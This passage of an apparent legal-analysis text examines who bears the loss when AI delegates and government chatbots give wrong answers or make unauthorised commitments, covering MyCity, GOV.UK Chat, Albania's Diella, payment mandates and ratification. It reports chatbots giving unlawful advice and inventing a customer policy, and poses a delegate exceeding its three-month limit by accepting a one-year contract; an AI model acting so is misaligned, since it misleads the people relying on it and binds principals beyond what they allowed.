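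This changes the calculation of when a delegate should check with a person. Suppose software answers Richmond's question wrongly 2% of the time, and having an employee check the answer costs $10. Richmond's expected loss is 0.02 × $3,993, or about $80, so the check is worth making. But the agency's own expected loss is close to zero, because it keeps the money. An agency that counts only its own costs would never check. The law won't make it count the citizen's losses, so it has to choose to include them.

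Some mistakes also go unnoticed. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she doesn't qualify for a benefit, she probably won't apply, and no one will review the answer.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help people run businesses. In its press release, the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, found that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. It wrongly said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords didn't have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers.

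The city kept the chatbot online (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*) but strengthened its warning. The new text, quoted in The City's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), told users to double-check answers and not to use them "as legal or professional advice". This instruction was odd because the chatbot's main purpose was to answer questions about legal rules.

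Before the trouble with New York City's chatbot started, the city's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active despite widespread evidence it's encouraging illegal behavior* (2024). Kim meant that a government must not lose people's trust, but his statement was also fairly accurate as a prediction about lawsuits.

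*Merrill* and *Richmond* concern the federal government, but New York's courts are just as strict with people who rely on a city's mistakes. In Parkview Associates v. City of New York (1988), the city mistakenly gave a developer a permit for a tower taller than the zoning rules allowed. The state's highest court held that the city could still enforce the rules, and the developer eventually had to take down 12 storeys. A café owner who stopped taking cash because of a chatbot's answer would have a weaker case than a developer with a permit. The owner could still show an inspector the chat and ask for leniency.

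The chatbot's answer on tips is worse for the owner because the waiter can object as well as the city. A waiter whose employer kept the tips can sue for them, and no answer from the city's chatbot could waive the waiter's rights.

A later New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the chatbot still seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable," said it cost about half a million dollars, and said he would end it. His office did not yet have a date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026). The title of City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) suggests that he hasn't rejected the technology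 altogether.

### Automated legal guidance

MyCity was unusually bad, but official guidance can mislead people even when the software works as intended. *Automated Agencies*, by the law professors Blank and Osofsky, reports that the American federal government uses automated tools to answer millions of questions about the law each year. Blank and Osofsky studied these tools from 2019 to 2023. Most of the tools are simpler than MyCity. *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, by Lawsky, explains that they use what a person types or clicks to choose a prewritten passage.

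Blank and Osofsky's main concern is what they call "simplexity", which the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing describes as presenting the law as simpler than it is. Agencies have good reasons to simplify, and a federal statute requires them to write plainly. But a plain sentence may leave out the exception that applies to the reader. According to the summary of their 2025 book, *Automated Agencies*, agencies worsen the problem by making the guidance seem more personal than it is. Someone who has just answered ten questions about their income will naturally think the result is about them.

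Language models make simplexity harder to control. An agency's lawyers can review 500 prewritten passages and decide which exceptions to leave out, but a model composes its answers on the spot, so it may leave out a different exception each time without a lawyer reviewing the answer first.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, is a more careful attempt. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions in two public pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It launched in May 2026, runs on the model behind Anthropic's Claude, draws only on official guidance and links to the pages it used. It was 90% accurate in the government's own tests, a rate that would produce about 2,600 wrong answers to 26,000 questions.

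The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for people who can't afford tax advice, found lower accuracy on tax questions in a much smaller test. Its *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes an answer about the winter fuel payment, which some pensioners have to pay back if their income is over £35,000. The first line could leave someone thinking that no charge applied, although other income might take them over the threshold. The answer then suggested checking and linked to the right page, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed this.

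### What to tell the citizen

*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) tells users that the tool can state false information confidently and that they should check its answers against the linked pages. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) adds that the tool doesn't attempt to give advice. These warnings are better than MyCity's because users can act on them immediately. But saying "this isn't advice" doesn't tell an ordinary person what happens if they rely on a wrong answer. Blank and Osofsky make recommendations on both reliance and disclaimers, which should be addressed together.

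Someone who asked Richmond's question today should get an answer like this:

> Under the current rule, you can lose your disability pension if you earn 80% or more of your old job's current pay in any one calendar year, even if you earn less the next year. I'm an AI system and I haven't seen your file. If I'm wrong and you go over the limit, you could still lose the payments. I suggest asking the pensions office for your exact limit in writing before you accept the overtime.

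The first sentence includes the detail that cost Richmond his money. The warning is in the answer itself, so he would read it before agreeing to the overtime, and it makes clear who bears the loss.

The delegate shouldn't suggest that the office's letter would settle the matter, since under *Richmond* even a signed letter can't entitle someone to a payment that the statute forbids. But a person with the file is more likely to get the figure right, and written advice sometimes gives legal protection that a chat may not. For example, if a taxpayer asks the American tax service for advice in writing, gives accurate information and reasonably relies on a wrong written reply from an "officer or employee", the law cancels any penalties the advice caused, though the tax is still due.

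If a choice can't be undone, such as giving up a pension or letting a deadline pass, the delegate should refer the question to an employee. If no employee is available before the deadline, the delegate should tell the person how to file a claim now and correct it later.

### Promises between states

International law lets a listener rely on an official's position much more readily. Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out who can commit a state to a treaty. A representative normally needs "full powers", a document from the state's authorities naming the person who may act for it, unless the states' practice or other circumstances show that they meant to do without one. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need the document because of the office they hold. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with the country they are posted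 to without full powers, but need them to bind their state to it.

A treaty concluded by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Under Article 47, though, a state that has restricted its representative's authority to agree can't rely on the restriction unless it told the other negotiating states beforehand, a rule that would have helped the Merrills.

A foreign minister can also bind a state without a treaty. In July 1919 a Danish diplomat asked Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, about Denmark's plans to claim all of Greenland. Ihlen replied a week later that Norway "would not make any difficulty". Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931, and Denmark took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice. In Legal Status of Eastern Greenland (1933), the court held Norway to Ihlen's reply because he had answered another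 country's diplomat as foreign minister, on behalf of his government, about a subject within his responsibilities. The reply was binding even though he gave it orally.

In the Nuclear Tests cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its officials' public statements. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said in a communiqué, at press conferences, on television and at the United Nations that France would finish these tests that year. The court held that a public declaration can create a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. It inferred the intention from the words and the circumstances, but said it would interpret strictly any statement that limited a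 state's freedom.

That caution helped Mali in a later border dispute with Burkina Faso. Mali's president had told a journalist in 1975 that his government would obey a commission's ruling even if it put the border through his capital. In 1986 the court decided that his remark was not a binding promise, because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement if they had wanted one.

An avatar that reads an approved script could meet these tests. If a foreign minister approves the sentence "We will not object to your claim" and the ministry publishes a video of an avatar reading it, the minister has made the statement, even though the avatar delivered it. The avatar doesn't need full powers of its own, just as the television set didn't in the French case. It also couldn't hold them, because the Convention defines full powers as a document that names a person.

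A live clone is a harder case. Suppose an ambassador puts the Danish question to a foreign minister's clone, and it replies that there will be no difficulty. The ambassador's government could argue that the promise is binding because the ministry presented the clone as the minister's double and courts judge intention by what a state says in public. But no minister intended the promise, and a diplomat who knows that the speaker is software has good reason to ask for confirmation. No international court has decided such a case. The state would probably not be bound if it disowned the answer at once, but months of silence could look like acceptance.

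### Victoria Shi and Diella

Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced an AI-generated spokesperson, Victoria Shi, in May 2024. Ministry staff write and check the statements she reads on consular matters, such as help for Ukrainians abroad. Each video has a QR code linking to the written version on the ministry's website.

That makes her an avatar. The text she reads is as official as it would be in a press release, though consular notices don't usually make promises to other states.

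The QR code is meant to deal with forgery, a serious danger for Ukraine. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. If a video's words don't match the text on the ministry's site, viewers should disregard it. A forger can include a QR code too, so going directly to the ministry's site is safer than scanning the code. A match proves only that the ministry published the words. A foreign government would still have to judge from the text whether the minister meant them as a legal commitment.

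Albania's AI minister, Diella, has a less certain role. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, helping people get official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would take over public tenders and make them free of corruption. A week later, it gave a video address to parliament over loud protests from the opposition, which called the appointment unconstitutional.

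Diella, Albania's virtual minister, doesn't have a minister's legal power. The constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, so software can't qualify. The president's decree avoided this problem by making Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. Rama therefore answers for Diella politically, and the legal power to award a contract has to come from procurement law and the public bodies it authorises.

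The software's promised honesty also depends on the people behind it. In December 2025 prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest over alleged tender-rigging. In early 2026 the actress Anila Bisha, who had agreed to provide the assistant's face and voice, went to court, saying she had never agreed to the government using them for a minister.

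A building firm that hears from Diella that it has won a road contract should check which public body made the award, and who signed it, before hiring anyone. Calling the software a minister doesn't give it a foreign minister's power to bind Albania abroad, so a foreign government that gets a promise from Diella should ask Rama or the foreign minister to confirm it.

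## Recording authority and correcting mistakes

Many disputes about what a delegate could agree to would be shorter if the principal had first written down the limits. The delegate can check a deal against this written record, called a mandate, before agreeing, and a court can treat it as evidence of actual authority.

### Writing a mandate

Ms Lindqvist, the executive whose delegate received the offer of a one-year price lock, might give it this one:

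| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Part 3310 only, no substitutes |
| Counterparties | Two named suppliers |
| Amount | Up to 4,000 units a month at up to $42 each, and $450,000 across all orders |
| Dates | Orders from 1 December to 28 February, each for delivery within three months |
| May do alone | Ask for offers, confirm orders within these limits, give delivery dates from the stock system |
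| Needs her approval | Longer contracts, new terms (including arbitration clauses), admissions and waivers |
| Must keep private | The price and quantity limits |
| If she can't be reached | Ask the supplier for more time, then ask her deputy, then let the offer lapse |
| Who can change or end it | Ms Lindqvist or the finance director |

The $450,000 total stops a supplier from splitting a large deal into small ones. "No substitutes" is there because a spending limit restricts only the amount spent. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of a user who authorises up to $500 for office supplies without saying whether the software may change brands, try an unfamiliar shop, sign up for a subscription or pay extra for fast delivery.

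Separate software should enforce the numerical limits in a delegate's instructions, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions. Ideally, the other side's systems should enforce those limits too.

To end a mandate, the company should switch the delegate off and email both suppliers the same day, because the delegate's apparent authority can outlast the mandate. It should also withdraw any offers the delegate has already made. If the delegate offered to buy 2,000 units on Monday and Ms Lindqvist shuts it down on Tuesday, a supplier who hasn't heard from her may still be able to accept on Wednesday.

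### How a third party can check

None of this helps a supplier who can't see the mandate. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that would let third parties verify that they are dealing with an AI, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted it to take particular actions. The user issues the credential, and a cryptographic signature reveals any later change to it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards people use when they let an app read their calendar.

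The credential can also describe what the AI can't do. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's AI logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it a patient's whole file, including a specialist's video that it can't process, and the doctor overlooks the small caveat in the AI's diagnosis. If the credential had described the AI as text-only, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

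Many delegates currently use their principal's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends access tokens that name both the user and the software. With such a token, a shop's records would show that the piano buyer's assistant placed the order for her, rather than that she placed it herself. *AI Identity* (2026) explains why the older standards fit delegates badly. OAuth 2.0 was designed for situations where a person is there to consent and one program is dealing with one service, but a delegate may act hours later and through several services in a row.

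Google has developed the idea furthest for shopping. It announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in securely. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version, which uses two linked mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the delegate may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay and with which card.

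Suppose the woman gives up on second-hand pianos. She wants a particular digital piano from either of two shops, for at most $900, as soon as one is in stock. The purchase would go like this:

1. Her assistant drafts both mandates as "open" mandates, which contain conditions but no final basket.
2. Ordinary software, with no language model in it, shows her the conditions. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
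3. When a shop has the piano, the assistant fills a basket and the shop signs the details, including the price.
4. The assistant signs "closed" versions of both mandates, which it ties to that exact basket.
5. The shop checks the items and its own name against the checkout mandate. The card provider and payment processor check the price against the payment mandate.
6. Each side returns a signed receipt.

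The shop doesn't need to see the $900 limit, because that is in the payment mandate. The woman can therefore prove that her assistant has authority without revealing the most she would pay, which an email saying "I can agree to anything up to $900" can't do. (A shop that processes its own payments might still see the figure.)

If the shop can't tell whether the basket meets one of her conditions, it must refuse the mandate, but it can ask her to come back and approve the purchase herself. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A sample mandate in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts an hour, though someone waiting for a piano to come into stock would need longer.

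Such checks aren't yet routine. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by AI. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that shops, card issuers and networks don't normally exchange information about what a consumer authorised. AP2 covers payments at a checkout, which leaves out most of the commitments that cause trouble. A landlord who gets an email reading "yes, we'll take the flat" has no mandate to inspect. The best check is still to phone the tenant on a number the landlord already had.

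### Valid signatures on unwanted deals

FBT Gibbons describes an office manager who tells an AI to reorder "the usual" printer toner. It is out of stock, so the AI buys a substitute from a new shop and pays extra for overnight delivery. The account is genuine, the card is valid, the price is below the spending limit and the toner arrives, but it is still unclear whether the manager's instruction allowed a different toner from a different shop.

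A signed mandate would narrow this dispute, but someone still has to turn the user's request into specific conditions. AP2 leaves that to the delegate, which must repeat its understanding back to the user before she approves it. If the woman asked for "a digital piano I can practise Chopin on" and the assistant drafted "digital piano, 61 keys or more", she might well approve the draft without noticing that Chopin's music needs more than 61 keys, and end up with the wrong piano even though every signature was valid.

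She would probably still have to pay the shop, because her signed mandate would give the assistant apparent authority. Her complaint is against the company that made the assistant.

AP2 has an option that lets the company behind the delegate sign in place of the user. The shop's position is weaker under this option because it has to trust that company to have obtained her consent. If the company's software signed without asking her, the shop would hold a valid signature but no evidence of anything she did.

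A signature also doesn't establish that the signer had the power to grant permission. A clerk who may buy only paper can sign a technically perfect mandate for $20,000 of office furniture. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that current protocols can establish technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority or who is responsible for what the AI does.

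### What to log

When a deal goes wrong, someone has to reconstruct how a broad instruction became a particular commitment. FBT Gibbons expects that if the system can't show this, the party best placed to explain it may end up with the loss. A useful log would contain:

- the principal's instructions in her own words, and the version of the mandate then in force;
- the full exchange with the third party, including any notice about the delegate's limits;
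- the records the delegate consulted, and which model and settings it was using;
- each request for approval, exactly as the principal saw it, with her answer and the time;
- any change or withdrawal of authority, and when each third party learned of it.

The exact wording of approval requests matters because a principal who approved "piano, about $900" hasn't clearly approved $950 plus delivery.

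These records can help a principal in a dispute. If the piano seller claims that nobody told him the assistant couldn't accept a price, the log may show that someone did. The records can also be used against the principal, as happened to the South Korean games company Krafton.

### Krafton and the deleted chats

Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if sales hit certain targets. The contract left the studio's leaders in charge and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. When forecasts suggested that the extra payment would fall due, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, looked for a way to avoid it. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Krafton's head of corporate development warned Kim that dismissing the leaders for cause wouldn't free the company from the obligation without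 risking a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be "difficult to cancel" but produced a plan for taking over the studio when he pressed.

In March 2026, the Delaware judge Lori Will found in Fortis Advisors v. Krafton that Krafton had followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, she quoted the chatbot's strategies and matched them to Kim's later actions, including locking the studio out of the channels it needed to release its game. She ruled that Krafton had breached the contract. She reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for meeting the targets by 258 days, leaving damages for a later phase.

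Kim had deleted the original chats, but the court still saw ChatGPT's advice because he had pasted its answers into Slack messages to colleagues, as Levine and Medina (2026) explain in *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial*. The chats dated from before Krafton could reasonably have expected a lawsuit.

ChatGPT was advising Kim, not speaking for him, but instructions to a delegate can be just as revealing. If Ms Lindqvist tells her delegate to "keep the other supplier hoping until we've signed", a court may later read that instruction.

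Deleting logs once a dispute looks likely is usually worse than keeping them. In May 2026 another Delaware judge imposed sanctions over lost Signal messages about the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) reports that key people in the deal had changed their message-retention settings after being told to preserve evidence. A company can decide in advance to delete routine chats after, say, a year, but it needs to suspend deletion as soon as it expects a claim. Levine and Medina advise preserving the AI's custom instructions as well as its conversations, and warn that some consumer apps delete temporary chats after 30 days.

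### Heppner and privilege

What a person tells an AI about a legal problem may not be as confidential as what they tell a lawyer, though people sometimes assume it is. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing federal fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare reports outlining his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording those exchanges, and Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read them.

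Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's documents didn't become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. A separate rule protects "work product", meaning material prepared for litigation. But Rakoff limited it to material that lawyers or their agents prepare, and Heppner had acted on his own. If his lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent for the purposes of privilege.

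Other courts have been more protective. Levine and Medina describe a Michigan case in which a federal court refused to make a plaintiff hand over exchanges with ChatGPT. The court reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so using it didn't disclose anything to an opponent. Courts in Colorado and Texas have also treated AI chats as work product. Part of the difference arises because people lose work-product protection mainly by disclosing material to an adversary, but can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider. But the courts also disagree about whether work product needs a lawyer's involvement.

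Privilege doesn't cover messages that a delegate sends to the other side. The risk is that the client's private instructions to the delegate could also be disclosed. A client who wants to discuss her weakest arguments should do so with her lawyer. If the lawyer wants to involve an AI, the lawyer should direct its use and choose a service that promises confidentiality.

### Cursor's invented policy

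In April 2025 a customer of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, asked its support service about a problem using it on more than one device. "Sam", an AI support bot, incorrectly replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." He added that customers could use Cursor on several machines and that the answer had come from an AI.

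Truell's correction was good because he posted it where people were discussing the mistake, gave the true rule and didn't blame the customer for believing Sam. But the company seems to have learned of the error from a public argument, and a Reddit post doesn't reach everyone who got the wrong answer by email. To reach them, Cursor would have had to search its support logs for other customers who had been told about the one-device rule and write to each of them.

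Sam's mistake took away something customers already had, so withdrawing it cost Cursor little. Undoing a commitment that the other side likes is harder.

### Telling people before deciding

Suppose Ms Lindqvist's delegate accepts the price lock at 2:10 p.m. on Tuesday, committing the company to 40,000 units at $41 over a year, when it is only authorized to make commitments of up to three months. It should tell her at once what it sent, to whom, and which limit it exceeded. If she doesn't open the message within an hour, the delegate should contact her deputy.

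She should write to the supplier that afternoon, even if she hasn't decided what she wants:

> Our purchasing software accepted your one-year offer at 2:10 p.m. today. It was only authorized to agree to contracts of up to three months. Please don't reserve capacity or buy materials for the one-year order until you hear from me, which will be by noon tomorrow. Next month's order of 3,000 units is unaffected.

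The message should come from her, because the supplier has just learned that the software's statements about its own authority are unreliable. Its purpose is to stop the supplier from spending money on the deal. She should avoid writing "Don't worry, we'll make it work," which might adopt the contract, or "We refuse to perform," which might breach it, since a court that treats the software as the company's tool could hold that the contract has existed since 2:10.

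Meanwhile someone should stop the delegate from sending anything more, save its logs and check whether it has made the same mistake with the second supplier. (A company that has misinformed an investor has to correct the error without leaking anything new.)

### Adopting the deal or rejecting it

A principal who likes an unauthorised deal can ratify it. Under the Restatement, the deal then generally takes effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The principal has to ratify the whole deal, so Ms Lindqvist can't keep the $41 price and drop the promise to buy 40,000 units. She must also ratify it before the supplier withdraws or circumstances change so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair.

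A principal can ratify a commitment without signing anything, through conduct that reasonably suggests consent. If the piano buyer learns on Saturday that her assistant agreed to $950, lets the seller deliver the piano and plays it for three weeks, she has very probably ratified the price and can't keep the piano while paying only $900.

Silence can have the same effect if the principal knows about the deal, could easily object and can see that the other side is relying on it. Hallock and Phillips waited more than two months to challenge their lawyer's settlement, while Harriette Blanton objected as soon as she heard. Ms Lindqvist would be in a similar position to Hallock and Phillips if she kept quiet for six weeks to see which way the market moved. A court is unlikely to let her keep the contract if prices rose but disown it if they fell.

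Accepting a delivery is usually good evidence of ratification, but here it could be ambiguous. The company had already ordered 3,000 units for next month at the same $41. If those units arrive after the mistake, the supplier may take the company's payment as the first instalment of the annual contract. That's why she distinguishes the two orders in her message.

A principal generally has to know the important facts before she can ratify. If the buyer thinks the agreed price was $900, playing the piano doesn't mean she accepts $950. Once she learns the actual price, she needs to object promptly and offer to return the piano. A principal who deliberately never opens her delegate's reports is in a weaker position, because a court may decide that she took the risk of not knowing.

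All these rules assume that an agent acted, and software isn't one. Courts could get much the same result by treating the principal's later conduct as her own acceptance. But under the strict instrument rule there is nothing to ratify, because the company was bound when the delegate sent the message. Ms Lindqvist would then need a defence such as mistake, or the supplier's agreement to cancel. She is most likely to get that agreement on Tuesday afternoon, before the supplier has bought any steel.

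### Who pays

If the contract binds the company, the company bears the loss first. If it doesn't, the supplier may be left with materials it can't use and no human agent to sue. Either may then try to recover its losses from the developer.

California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

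An airline in California therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, as Air Canada tried to do. But the statute only removes a defence, and the plaintiff still has to prove a claim. The statute covers both the company that made a delegate and the person who used it, without dividing the loss between them. The piano buyer could still argue that the seller must have known a $5,000 bid was a mistake, since that argument is about what the seller knew. It's less clear whether the statute matters in an ordinary contract claim for the price, where the seller is seeking payment more than alleging harm.

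The developer's terms usually determine how much the principal can recover from the developer. Consumer software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at a small sum, such as a year's fees. For a delegate that costs $20 a month, the cap would be $240, which covers the extra $50 on the piano but little of the loss from a bad price lock. Consumer law may override some of these caps. A business buyer can negotiate, and should at least ask the developer to pay for losses caused when a spending limit or approval check fails. The buyer also needs a right to the logs, because it can't prove which of the two failed without them.

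A fair allocation of the loss depends on what went wrong. If Ms Lindqvist set a three-month limit and the software ignored it, the developer was in the best position to prevent the mistake. If her instruction was "get us a good deal on parts", she was in the best position to prevent it. A supplier who keeps buying materials after reading her message is solely responsible for that part of the loss. Standard terms, however, often make the principal pay in all but the last case.

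Banks can reverse card charges through a separate dispute process. FBT Gibbons notes that this process is designed to catch stolen cards and hijacked accounts, so it works poorly when a genuine delegate exceeds its authority. A shop might lose a payment that it would have kept in court. AP2's signed mandates and receipts would give the shop better evidence, but the protocol leaves disputes for others to handle.

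Insurance can cover some of the remaining risk for businesses. In May 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy through the startup Armilla. According to PYMNTS, it covers court claims against a business by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. A customer's lawsuit over a chatbot's false refund rule fits that description. Ms Lindqvist's price lock may not, because the company would lose money if it honoured the contract and the market price fell, but the supplier would have no grounds to sue.
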